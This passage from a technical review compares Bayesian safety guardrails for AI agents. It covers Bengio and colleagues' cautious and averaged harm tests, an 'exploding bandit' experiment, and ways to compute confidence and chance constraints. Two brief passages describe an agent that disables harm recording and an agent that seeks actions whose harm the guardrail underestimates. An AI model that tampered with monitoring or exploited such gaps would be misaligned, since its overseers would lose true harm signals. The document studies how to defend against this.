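Bengio and colleagues show that this limit on the posterior can hardly be improved. In their example with two theories, the first observation is always a 1 under the false theory but is a 1 only with probability δ under the true one. With probability δ, therefore, a misleading 1 appears and cuts the true theory's posterior to roughly δ times its prior (if that prior was small). All later observations are coin flips under both theories, so the posterior never recovers.

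The 1 − δ in the bound is a probability over the data that the true theory might generate, so it is a form of coverage, not posterior confidence. It also isn't the probability that an approved action is safe, because an approved action can still cause harm with probability up to C even when the bound holds.

For the committee, with a prior of 0.1 on each member, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both values above are much larger. At α = 0.1 the test happens to keep every member while they are tied, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will keep any of them after the next observation. A designer generally doesn't know the prior of the true theory, and can only choose an α small enough to protect every theory whose prior exceeds some threshold.

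They also prove a bound for independent observations from one fixed distribution. In this case, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The rule has no α to set, but the result doesn't give the number of observations needed.

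### How close this is to the confidence constraint

The cautious test and the confidence constraint both require the violation rate to be below a threshold under every hypothesis in some set. The confidence constraint accepts any set that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior, so a planner can leave out the hypotheses under which its plan exceeds the threshold. The cautious test instead uses a set that depends only on the posterior, not on the action.

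The cautious test can be stricter than the confidence constraint because it always keeps the leading theory, whatever α is. Suppose the leading theory has 4% of the posterior, 96 others have 1% each, and an action is harmful only under the leading theory. The confidence constraint at δ = 0.05 accepts the action because it is safe under theories with 96% of the posterior, but the cautious test blocks it.

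It can also be far looser, because the theories it keeps may hold only a small share of the posterior. If the leading theory has 10% and 900 others have 0.1% each, the test keeps only the leading theory at α = 0.04. It would approve an action that is harmless under that theory and disastrous under the other 900.

Suppose there are N theories with equal priors, and α < δ/N, as the bound requires. Each theory that the cautious test drops has a posterior probability below α, so the dropped theories together hold less than N × δ/N = δ of the posterior. The kept theories therefore form a credible set holding more than 1 − δ of the posterior, and any action that passes the cautious test also satisfies the confidence constraint at ε = C and the same δ. This implication can fail when α is larger.

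### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, here ten, and receives a random reward. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list v\* specifies which features are worth a point, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list. The actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists and updates them after every reward.

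If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. E is roughly the highest average reward expected among the ten arms, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An arm whose average equals E sets off an explosion on half its pulls, an arm one point lower on 16%, and an arm two points lower on 2.3%. Bengio and colleagues intend this to model conflicts between profit and safety.

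An episode lasts at most 25 steps. At each step, a guardrail removes every arm it classifies as too dangerous, and the agent picks from the rest, tending to choose arms with a high expected reward. If no arm is left, the episode ends, so a guardrail can easily achieve zero deaths by refusing every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several values of C: the averaged test, the cautious test at various values of α, the product rule from the result for independent data, and a test that uses the true list, which the other guardrails lack.

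| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True list | near zero when C is small enough, high at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the averaged test |
| Averaged | zero when C is small, frequent when it is larger | generally lower than with the true list |
| Cautious, α near 0 | low, even at larger C | low |
| Cautious, middling α | similar to the averaged test | similar to the averaged test |
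| Cautious, α near 1 | frequent | rises with α up to a point, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Product rule | similar to cautious with a low α | similar to cautious with a low α |

Even the guardrail with the true list loses many agents at C = 0.1, mostly because the risk accumulates over repeated steps. With a 10% risk on each of 25 steps, the agent dies with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. To keep the risk for a whole episode at 5%, C would have to be about 0.002. So some of the deaths under every guardrail come from the high threshold rather than from mistakes about the list.

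At α near 1, the guardrail uses only the one or two most probable lists, and the agent often dies. This is some evidence against planning with a single best guess, although a bandit is very different from a robot. At α near 0, the guardrail keeps so many lists that nearly every arm looks dangerous under at least one of them. At intermediate values, the cautious test did about as well as the averaged one, sometimes worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. Bengio and colleagues don't identify a setting at which it is reliably better.

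The bound is little help in choosing an intermediate α. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. On the first step, when all the lists are tied, α = 0.1 would keep ten of the 1,024, and their order in the program would determine which ten. The values of α that let the agent do something useful are probably well outside the range where the theorem applies.

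### When the cautious estimate was too low

A second experiment measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent picked arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths. For this bandit, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative once α exceeds about 0.001. The observed frequency was well above this bound for larger α.

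But the frequency was high because of the harmless actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm. This is probably because such an action is near the top of the range. Most other plausible lists give it a lower average reward, so a handful of them often includes no estimate as high as the true value. For a safe action, almost any set of lists includes an estimate that is too high. An overall success rate is therefore a poor way to judge a guardrail, which is meant to catch the dangerous actions.

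### What a bandit can't show about constraints learned from people

The bandit's design suits the averaged test unusually well. Every episode draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent starts with, and the agent's model of the rewards is exactly right. The averaged probabilities are therefore accurate across episodes, so about 5% of the actions rated at 5% explode, and the expected number of deaths per episode is at most 25C. A posterior computed from demonstrations isn't guaranteed to be accurate in this way. The experiment doesn't test what either guardrail does when the agent's model is wrong.

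The design also hides the main weakness of averaging, which is that a plan like P can violate the constraint repeatedly. In the bandit, the first explosion ends the episode and the next episode has a new hidden list, so a single cause can't produce a long series of violations.

The agent also knows the limit E that defines harm. It is unsure only about the rewards, and it learns something about which arms are dangerous from every reward it receives. In constraint learning, the rule itself is unknown, and a robot may get no signal when it breaks the rule. Uncertainty would probably last longer there than in the bandit, which should make the choice of test matter more, but this experiment can't measure how much more.

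In principle, the cautious test has a clear advantage in one case that is relevant to constraints learned from feedback. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that defines harm as what actually happens with one that defines it as whatever gets recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so more data doesn't change their relative probabilities. Suppose the theory about actual harm has 2% of the posterior, the theory about records has 98%, and an action would disable the recording. If the first theory counts this as certain harm and the second as no harm, the averaged probability of harm is 0.02, and a guardrail with C = 0.05 allows the action. A cautious test with α = 0.01 keeps both theories and blocks the action before any tampering has occurred. The bandit experiment doesn't test this argument because it has no recording to tamper with.

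Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. A simple theory can remain consistent with any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. They also worry that an agent could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, which the bandit's agent doesn't try to do. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short forum note, objects that nobody can independently check the bound's central condition that the true theory is among the candidates.

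### Later proposals from the same group

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which shares several authors with the bandit paper, proposes a guardrail that combines the two approaches. The guardrail raises a warning if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. One part of the system generates plausible readings of an instruction, and another estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them. That probability can be higher than the probability of violating any single reading. For example, if an action has a 3% chance of violating each of two readings and never violates both at once, it has a 6% chance of violating at least one.

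The most recent proposal goes back to averaging. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system trained to approximate posterior probabilities without any reward for the effects of its answers. Its guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system gives an answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by α or more. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). This α has nothing to do with the share of the running total in the cautious test.)

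Unlike a cap of ε, a limit on the increase allows a higher probability of harm when the probability was already high. At α = 0.7, which allows the odds roughly to double, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to just over 2%, but release one that raised it from 20% to 33%. Small increases can also accumulate. If a hundred answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, and these increases summed, a 1% probability of harm would become 60%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, and they acknowledge that someone has to check or assume that an ideal guardrail would meet it.

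The probabilities in this guardrail are averages over many possible models of the world, so a minority warning can be outweighed, as in the committee example. The paper explicitly defines safety relative to the posterior, not the truth, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. If a statement is ambiguous, a dangerous reading automatically raises the estimated harm, as the paper says, but only in proportion to that reading's posterior probability, so an unlikely reading can have too little effect.

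None of this has yet led to a second trial. The 2026 paper is theoretical. LawZero, the nonprofit where much of the team works, describes it in a statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them. LawZero's research page lists no new comparison of averaged and cautious screening.

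## How is each requirement computed, and at what cost?

The exploding bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, so a program can go through all of them. A learned constraint usually has a continuous range of hypotheses, so the planner has to sample them from the posterior. Checking the averaged constraint then takes one simulated run per sampled hypothesis, while checking the confidence constraint can take about a thousand runs per hypothesis. If only the constraint is uncertain, the planner can avoid most of the extra simulation by reusing its runs. Finding the best plan is harder than checking a given one, and most methods do it by enforcing a stricter condition than the requirement.

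### Checking the averaged constraint

N simulated runs of a plan π give an estimate of its averaged violation rate, E[v | D]. Each run is paired with a new hypothesis θ drawn from the posterior, and scores 1 if it breaks θ and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the share of 1s.

One run gives almost no information about v(π, θ) for the hypothesis it belongs to, but the average doesn't require v for any particular hypothesis. Given θ, the record is 1 with probability v(π, θ), so over random draws of θ it is 1 with probability v̄ = E[v | D]. The standard error of the share is therefore

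√(v̄(1 − v̄)/N).

For a rate of 5%, this is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.2 with 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on how much v varies across the posterior.

Simulating several runs per hypothesis is usually a waste. With M hypotheses and K runs for each, the variance of the estimate is

Var(v)/M + E[v(1 − v)]/(MK),

and a larger K reduces only the second term. Take the workbench robot with μ = 50 cm and σ = τ = 10 cm, at a planned clearance of 73.3 cm. If the planner spreads 10,000 runs over 10,000 hypotheses, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. With 100 runs for each of 100 hypotheses, it is 1.0. Repeated runs make sense only when a hypothesis costs much more to draw than a run costs to simulate, for example if the sampler has to train a policy for every candidate constraint.

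To get a guarantee, a planner should compare ε with an upper bound on the violation probability rather than with the estimate. Geng and Xie (2019) describe such a bound, from Nemirovski and Shapiro, in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. Given the number of violations in N runs, the bound is the highest violation rate at which the probability of seeing that many violations or fewer is at least η. At η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a plan passes with at most 38 violations in 1,000 runs, or with none in 59. The resulting 95% confidence concerns the sampling of runs, not the posterior.

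### Checking the confidence constraint

The confidence constraint requires the violation rate v for each hypothesis. The direct method draws M hypotheses, simulates K runs under each, and estimates each v as the fraction of those K runs that break the constraint. It then checks whether at least a fraction 1 − δ of the hypotheses have estimates no greater than ε. Equivalently, it checks whether the (1 − δ)-quantile of the estimates is at most ε. The method takes M × K runs in total.

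K must be large to reliably classify hypotheses whose violation rates are close to ε. If ε = 0.05 and K = 100, a hypothesis with a true violation rate of 0.06 produces five or fewer violations 44% of the time, so the planner often counts it as acceptable. A hypothesis with a rate of 0.04 produces six or more 21% of the time, and the planner then wrongly counts it as too dangerous. Hypotheses far from the threshold need fewer runs. Twenty runs are almost certainly enough to show that a rate of 0.5 is too high, so the planner can save time by stopping early.

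The table shows the effect on the workbench robot at 82.9 cm, where the posterior confidence that v ≤ 5% is exactly 95%. Its values are for very large M, so the only errors come from the runs under each hypothesis.

| Runs per hypothesis | Violations allowed | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.3% |
| 19 | 0 | 89.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 95.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% |

With one run per hypothesis, a hypothesis passes if that run has no violation, so the method estimates 1 − E[v | D]. A planner that used this number would enforce the averaged constraint, with δ as the threshold. The jump between 19 and 20 runs is a counting artefact, because one violation in 20 is exactly 5% and one in 19 is slightly more.

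The two kinds of misclassification nearly cancel for this robot at 100 runs per hypothesis, but they don't always. Plan Q breaks the constraint on 4% of runs under every hypothesis, so its true posterior confidence is 100%. With the same number of runs, the estimate would be about 79%, and the planner would reject a plan that satisfies the requirement. The estimate reaches 95% only at about 1,000 runs per hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, that is a million runs, while an averaged estimate with a similar standard error needs 1,000.

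### Reusing the same runs

When only the constraint is uncertain, the robot's motion doesn't depend on θ, so the planner can simulate 1,000 runs instead of a million. It records the closest distance on each run and compares every distance with every sampled clearance. That still requires a million comparisons, but a comparison usually takes far less compute than a simulation.

The drawback of sharing runs is that an unlucky set affects all the hypotheses together. For the workbench robot, 1,000 shared runs add a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points to the estimated confidence, which is tolerable. For plan Q, if the same runs break the constraint under every hypothesis, the estimated confidence is either 100% or 0%, and with 1,000 runs it is 0% about one time in twenty.

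An agent that is also unsure about its own motion can't use this shortcut, because it must simulate each hypothesis separately. If a formula gives v(π, θ), as it does for the workbench robot, no simulation is needed.

### Why finding the best plan is hard

The averaged constraint is an ordinary chance constraint with θ as one more random quantity. Geng and Xie explain that, under a chance constraint, computing the probability of a violation can be hard even for one plan, and the set of acceptable plans is often non-convex. Chance-constrained optimisation is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP.

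Research on the confidence side mostly starts from the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010. It looks for the policy π with the highest return y such that

P(ρ(π, P̃) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P̃ stands for the uncertain probabilities of moving between states and ρ is the policy's expected return if those probabilities are correct. If a run returns −1 when it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, ρ equals −v. The best y then gives the smallest ε at which any policy can satisfy the confidence constraint. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, credit Delage and Mannor with the result that optimising this criterion is NP-hard.

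That result concerns uncertain dynamics with known rewards, so it doesn't automatically apply to a robot that knows how it moves but is unsure what is forbidden. A small example shows that the robot's problem is hard too. Suppose the robot has to pass through a series of walls, each with several coloured doors, and each of n equally probable hypotheses forbids all the doors of a different colour. A route breaks the constraint under one hypothesis for each colour it uses, so the safest route uses as few colours as possible. Finding the smallest set of colours that includes at least one door colour from every wall is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. Because the motion is deterministic, this difficulty affects the averaged constraint as much as the confidence constraint.

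An easier substitute for the averaged constraint is the cap on the expected number of forbidden steps under the mean constraint. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming finds the best policy under this cap efficiently. But in the door example, the cap counts two red doors separately even though one hypothesis covers both, so the planner misses the advantage of sticking to one colour.

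### Enforcing the threshold throughout a credible set

The usual substitute for the confidence constraint is to fix a credible set before planning and require v(π, θ) ≤ ε for every hypothesis in it. This is sufficient because the set contains θ with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and the plan meets the threshold whenever θ is in the set. Behzadian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for returns, and the same argument applies to constraints.

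In their setting, the planner chooses the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in the set. This too is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, but it becomes manageable if the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action. With the same independence, the worst case for a learned constraint could forbid every suspicious place at once, even if each hypothesis forbids only one.

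If the dynamics are known and the planner caps the expected number of forbidden steps, each hypothesis about what is forbidden adds one linear condition on the policy. The planner can impose a few hundred of these conditions together and still use linear programming, without assuming the states are independent.

Credible sets are often too strict because the planner fixes them without considering the plan. The confidence constraint requires only that the hypotheses under which the plan meets the threshold hold 1 − δ of the posterior. A credible set may include many hypotheses under which the plan misses it. For the workbench robot, the set of all required clearances up to 66.4 cm holds 95% of the posterior and gives the correct planned clearance, 82.9 cm. A symmetric 95% interval extends to 69.6 cm and gives 86.0 cm. The plan needs about 3 cm more because the symmetric interval leaves out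 the lowest requirements, which are easy to satisfy, and includes higher ones instead.

An example from Behzadian and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. An action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their probabilities have a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, so the bad outcome has an average probability of about 5%. The exactly computed expected return that the action achieves with 80% posterior probability is 0.153. A standard credible set, built without regard to the rewards, guarantees only −0.06. Much of the uncertainty is about the split between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return because their rewards are equal, but the set allows the bad outcome's probability to vary just as widely.

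Behzadian and colleagues therefore change the shape of the set. Their algorithm finds a good policy for the average dynamics, narrows the set in the directions that affect that policy's return, and then resizes it to contain the required share of the posterior. In the example, this raises the guaranteed return to 0.16. For the same example, Lobo and colleagues report 0.025 for a standard set built from 100 posterior samples, and 0.17 for the percentile itself. Both 0.16 and 0.17 are above the exact value, probably because of sampling error. The action reaches 0.17 with a posterior probability of only about 73%.

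If the bad outcome counts as a violation, the exact calculation gives a violation rate of at most 7.7% with 80% confidence, while the worst case in Lobo and colleagues' credible set has a rate of 18%. A designer who applied a 10% threshold to that worst case would therefore reject an acceptable action.

The problem gets worse as the number of unknowns grows. Lobo and colleagues prove that credible sets can grow substantially with the number of states, even when the quantity that matters to a policy is no more uncertain. The same can happen with constraints. Suppose there are ten workbenches, each with its own unknown clearance and the same posterior as before, and the robot passes only one of them. A ball that holds 95% of the joint posterior extends 4.3 standard deviations in every direction. The robot would have to plan for a clearance of 109 cm at that workbench, when 82.9 cm would be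 enough.

Lobo and colleagues' algorithm takes a posterior quantile of each action's value as it computes the long-run value of each state, so it doesn't need to build a credible set. The resulting approximation to the percentile criterion is still cautious, but less so than one based on credible sets. A designer could likewise handle constraints by taking the quantile of the plan's own violation rate, as the confidence constraint requires.

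### Planning with a sample of hypotheses

The scenario approach replaces the credible set with a random sample. It draws N scenarios and looks for the best plan that is acceptable under all of them. If each scenario permits a convex set of plans (any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted) and a plan consists of d numbers, the probability that the sample produces a bad plan is at most

Σ (N choose i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N−i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

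A plan is bad if it has a probability above δ of being unacceptable under a new random scenario. The planner samples enough scenarios, N, that the sum bounding the probability of getting a bad plan is at most some small η. Garatti and Campi, in *Learning for Control*, stress that the bound holds for any distribution of scenarios and is exact for some problems.

The same theorem can produce either requirement, depending on what counts as a scenario. If a scenario is a hypothesis θ drawn from the posterior, and a plan is acceptable when v(π, θ) ≤ ε, the theorem gives the confidence constraint. If a scenario is a hypothesis together with one random run, and a plan is acceptable when that run has no violation, the theorem gives the averaged constraint with ε in place of δ.

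Either way, the guarantee gains another layer, because η allows for the chance that the drawn scenarios were unrepresentative. With d = 1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, the planner needs 135 scenarios. Cutting η to one in a million only doubles the number, to 270, so the extra layer costs little and a designer can make η negligible. Reducing δ is more expensive, because N grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ. The number of decision variables matters too. A convenient formula in Geng and Xie,

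N = (2/δ)(ln(1/η) + d),

gives 677 scenarios for ten variables at η = 0.001.

More scenarios also make the plan stricter, because it has to be acceptable under every one of them. With 135 hypotheses, the workbench robot typically plans a clearance of about 92 cm, while the confidence constraint requires 82.9 cm. With 135 random runs instead, it typically plans 86 cm, while the averaged constraint requires 73.3 cm. Thousands of scenarios would increase both clearances further.

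N can't be reduced just because only a few scenarios turn out to determine the plan. If three out of 500 scenarios fix the values of ten variables, Garatti and Campi show that replacing 10 with 3 in the formula is not valid without additional information, such as a prior over possible problems. They construct a case in which the substitution fails badly: a single scenario determines the solution, yet nearly every new scenario rules it out.

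Garatti and Campi also interpret the probability of an unacceptable scenario as a long-run frequency over a series of independent constraints. This interpretation doesn't apply to scenarios drawn from a posterior, because the true θ is the same in every run.

The convexity condition fails in many robot problems, since a path can go left or right of an obstacle but not through the middle. The planner can then find a plan by any method and test it on newly sampled hypotheses, using the upper bound from Nemirovski and Shapiro. If v exceeds ε for at most 38 of 1,000 new hypotheses, the plan satisfies the confidence constraint at δ = 0.05 with 95% sampling confidence. The test needs new hypotheses because a plan chosen for its results on one sample tends to look safer on that sample than it is.

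### Leaving some of the sample out

A less strict method lets the plan fail under a share δ of the sampled hypotheses, so the planner has to choose which ones to drop. Geng and Xie show how to write this as a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each sample. If a planner draws 1,000 hypotheses and may drop 50, there are about 10⁸⁵ combinations. Solvers don't try them all, but finding a solution can still be very slow.

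*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this choice by selecting the samples whose constraints it will enforce before the optimisation begins, which leaves only a convex problem. It draws the samples from an approximate posterior and weights them to correct for the approximation. It then keeps those with the largest weights until they make up the required share of the total weight, such as 90%.

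However, a sample's weight measures how far the approximation under-represents it, not how probable it is or how much it restricts the plan. If the approximation were perfect, all the weights would be equal and the order would be arbitrary. The experiments use 40 posterior samples per dataset, so with equal weights and a 90% requirement, the method would drop four at random. A better choice of four could give a plan with a much lower objective value, but finding the best four by brute force would mean solving up to 91,390 convex problems.

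The retained samples also don't form a credible set in the usual sense. They are a few dozen points from a continuous posterior, and a plan can be safe at all of them but unsafe between them. With 36 hypotheses and one decision variable, the scenario bound gives at most a 2% chance that the plan is unacceptable under more than a tenth of the posterior. With ten variables, the bound on that chance is close to 1, so it provides almost no guarantee.

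In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee about the true system for agents with uncertain dynamics. They require the expected cost to stay below a tightened limit under each of M sampled models. Their proof needs at least one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, which can take a very large number of draws. For example, if four state variables each match with probability e⁻⁵, a 95% chance of one good sample takes about 1.5 billion draws. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice.

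In two simulated control tasks, the paper's method kept within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that applied the limit only to the average dynamics exceeded it. That version takes the shortcut of planning for the average hypothesis, so the result isn't evidence against the averaged constraint. In another test, on a remote-controlled race car, the simpler version constrained the average of several cost estimates. This is closer to the averaged constraint, and it led to higher collision costs than constraining every estimate, but the test covered only three training runs.

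### Approximating the posterior instead

Jaiswal and colleagues write the whole optimisation problem in terms of the posterior. In the notation used here, they choose the plan π that minimises

E[f(π, θ) | D] subject to P(g(π, θ) ≤ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f is the cost and g is at most 0 when the plan is acceptable under θ. Setting g(π, θ) = v(π, θ) − ε turns this into the confidence constraint.

In Jaiswal and colleagues' service-desk example, the manager wants the fewest servers that keep the share of customers who have to wait below a limit. Given the arrival and service rates, queueing theory provides an exact formula for that share. The share is a probability over random arrivals, so it corresponds to v, and the limit corresponds to ε. Requiring the share to stay below the limit with posterior probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore a confidence constraint. The formula keeps the calculation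 manageable because the manager doesn't have to simulate a queue under each hypothesis. Jaiswal and colleagues leave to later work a general treatment of randomness that remains when the parameters are known.

They warn against replacing the posterior with samples, because the set of acceptable plans may no longer be convex. Suppose a robot chooses an arm speed and a wheel speed. One hypothesis limits the arm to a speed of 1, another limits the wheels to 1, and the rest set no limit. The first two each have probability 5%. At δ = 0.05, the robot may run the arm at 3 with the wheels still, or the wheels at 3 with the arm still. But the plan halfway between these runs both at 1.5 and breaks the constraint with probability 10%. A search that improves a plan by small steps can therefore get stuck on one side. In one of their examples, which has a normal posterior, the exact set of acceptable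 plans is convex, but the set computed from several thousand samples is not.

Jaiswal and colleagues instead approximate the posterior by variational inference. With a suitable family of approximating distributions and suitable constraint functions, the set of acceptable plans is convex again. The approximation introduces a bias that more computing time doesn't remove. They note that approximations fitted with the usual measure of closeness tend to underestimate the tails of the posterior, and the confidence constraint depends on those tails.

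The size of the bias depends on what the simpler family leaves out. Suppose the constraint involves the sum of two unknowns with a joint normal posterior, and the approximation treats them as independent. A plan that appears to have 95% confidence really has 94% if their correlation is 0.1, and 70% if it is 0.9.

In the staffing experiment, the variational method had no clear advantage. It took about 30 seconds to find a staffing level, roughly the same as a method that used 1,000 posterior samples, and the two gave similar answers. Using only 200 samples cut the time to 8 seconds but gave worse staffing levels. The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for the variational method, which is that it produces a convex set. A manager doesn't need one here, because the number of servers is a single whole number and they can try 17, then 18, then 19.

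## Does more data remove the difference?

Only data can reduce the uncertainty that makes the two requirements differ; faster algorithms just make them quicker to check. If demonstrations and feedback eventually identify the true constraint, the averaged constraint and the confidence constraint both become the ordinary chance constraint, v(π, θ\*) ≤ ε. Often the data can't identify it, and then one requirement may accept a plan that the other rejects, however much data arrives.

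### When the data identify the constraint

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed decision, the posterior mean, posterior quantile and CVaR of its expected cost all approach the true expected cost as data accumulate. When the cost counts violations, the true expected cost is v(π, θ\*). The theorem requires a prior that gives some probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the true one, and a cost that varies continuously with the hypothesis. It also requires data informative enough for a statistical test to eventually tell the true hypothesis from more distant ones. The gap between the mean and the quantile then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

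Planners that enforce the threshold throughout a credible set also become less cautious as more data shrinks the set. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023) constructs its constraints this way and obtains both a finite-sample guarantee and asymptotic convergence.

To see how fast the two requirements converge, suppose that somebody who knows the true constraint watches n independent runs of a plan and sees no violation. Before the runs, every violation rate v between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − v)ⁿ, so the posterior density of v is (n + 1)(1 − v)ⁿ. Its mean is

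∫ v (n + 1)(1 − v)ⁿ dv = 1/(n + 2),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.01 the averaged constraint requires n + 2 ≥ 100, so it accepts the plan after 98 clean runs.

For the confidence constraint, integrate the same density from ε to 1:

P(v > ε | D) = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

After n clean runs, the posterior probability that the violation rate exceeds 1% is 0.99^(n+1). With δ = 0.05, this probability must be at most 0.05, so n + 1 ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07. The plan therefore first meets the confidence constraint after 298 clean runs. After 98 clean runs, the posterior confidence that the rate is at most 1% is 63%.

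If the record contains one violation, the two figures rise to 198 and 472. A classical test, which uses no prior, would require 299 clean runs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes the same constant difference of one between the classical count and the count under a uniform prior.

The ratio of about three persists as data accumulates. For small ε, the averaged constraint needs about 1/ε clean runs and the confidence constraint needs about ln(1/δ)/ε, where ln(1/δ) is about 3 for δ = 0.05. After 10,000 clean runs, the strictest threshold the plan can meet is about 0.01% under the averaged constraint and 0.03% under the confidence constraint. If the threshold is fixed and the plan easily meets it, the plan just takes longer to satisfy the confidence constraint, but the difference remains if the designer tightens the threshold as the evidence improves.

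### What remains at the threshold

Planners rarely choose plans that easily meet the threshold, because extra safety usually takes more time or space. They choose plans as close to the limit as the requirement allows, and for those plans more data doesn't remove the difference between the two constraints.

Take the workbench robot again, with ε = δ = 0.05 and σ = 10 cm, and give it a flat prior for the required clearance. The posterior mean μ then varies from dataset to dataset around the true clearance θ\*, with standard deviation τ. To keep its true violation rate within 5%, the robot must plan for at least θ\* + 1.645σ. Under the averaged constraint it plans for μ + 1.645√(σ² + τ²), which falls short whenever

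(μ − θ\*)/τ < −1.645 (√(σ² + τ²) − σ)/τ.

The left side is a standard normal variable. When σ = τ, the right side is −0.68, so the true rate exceeds 5% in about 25% of datasets. Under the confidence constraint, the robot plans for μ + 1.645τ + 1.645σ, so the true rate exceeds 5% only if μ is more than 1.645τ too low, which happens in 5% of datasets for any τ.

| τ | Averaged: datasets with a true rate above 5% | Averaged: true rate if μ is 2τ too low | Confidence: datasets with a true rate above 5% | Confidence: true rate if μ is 2τ too low |
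|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 25% | 37% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 5 cm | 35% | 20% | 5% | 7.1% |
| 1 cm | 47% | 7.3% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 cm | 50% | 5.2% | 5% | 5.0% |

Reducing τ to a tenth of its value takes a hundred times as much data. As τ shrinks, the averaged constraint lets the violation rate exceed 5% in a larger share of datasets, because its margin for uncertainty shrinks faster than the errors it has to cover. For small τ, the margin is roughly proportional to τ²/σ, while a typical error in μ is about τ. As τ approaches zero, the averaged constraint behaves like a planner that acts on its single best estimate, and the violation rate exceeds 5% in half of all datasets. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) warns that acting on such plug-in estimates tends to lead to worse results than predicted.

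But the excess gets smaller as it gets more frequent. At τ = 0.1 cm, even an unlucky dataset gives a rate of only 5.2%, which few designers would mind. The 25% of datasets with an excess at τ = 10 cm are more serious, because some of them lead to rates of 30% or more.

Wu and colleagues' limit laws give the same pattern for large datasets in general. The posterior mean of the cost is below the true cost in about half of datasets, and the posterior (1 − δ)-quantile is below it in a fraction δ of them. By their formula, the CVaR over the worst 5% of the posterior is below the true cost in about 2% of datasets.

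The averaged constraint still meets its stated guarantee. In the robot example, the violation probability averaged over both datasets and runs is exactly 5%, whatever the true clearance is. *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data* (2024) proves that, for distributions with an unknown scale, Bayesian predictions with a suitable uninformative prior likewise have exactly the stated long-run success rate. But a robot has only one dataset, and its violation probability with that dataset can differ from 5%.

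### Choosing among many plans

Searching through many plans can make these errors worse, since a plan may pass only because the data happened to make it look safer than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with describing this "optimizer's curse", in which the estimated value of the option that looks best is too high on average.

Suppose the robot can choose among 20 passages, each beside a workbench with its own unknown clearance. All 20 are too narrow, with a true violation rate of 10%, so the planner should reject every one. At σ = τ = 10 cm, any given passage satisfies the averaged constraint in about 15% of datasets and the confidence constraint in 2.2%. The chance that at least one passage is accepted is 96% under the averaged constraint and 36% under the confidence constraint, far above the 5% a designer might have expected.

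With a hundred times as much data for each workbench, the chance drops to 0.2% under the averaged constraint and almost to zero under the confidence constraint. The extra data doesn't help with passages that are only just too narrow. If all 20 had a true rate just above 5%, the confidence constraint would still accept at least one in 64% of cases, and the averaged constraint would almost always accept one.

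A prior that matched how clearances vary would correct for the selection across many such choices, because it would pull unusually low estimates back towards typical values. The flat prior makes no such correction. *Valuing Winners* adds that the best correction depends on the aim, for example an accurate value for the chosen option or the smallest loss from choosing the wrong one. For a safety constraint, the violation rate estimated for the chosen plan has to be accurate.

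### Places the demonstrator had no reason to enter

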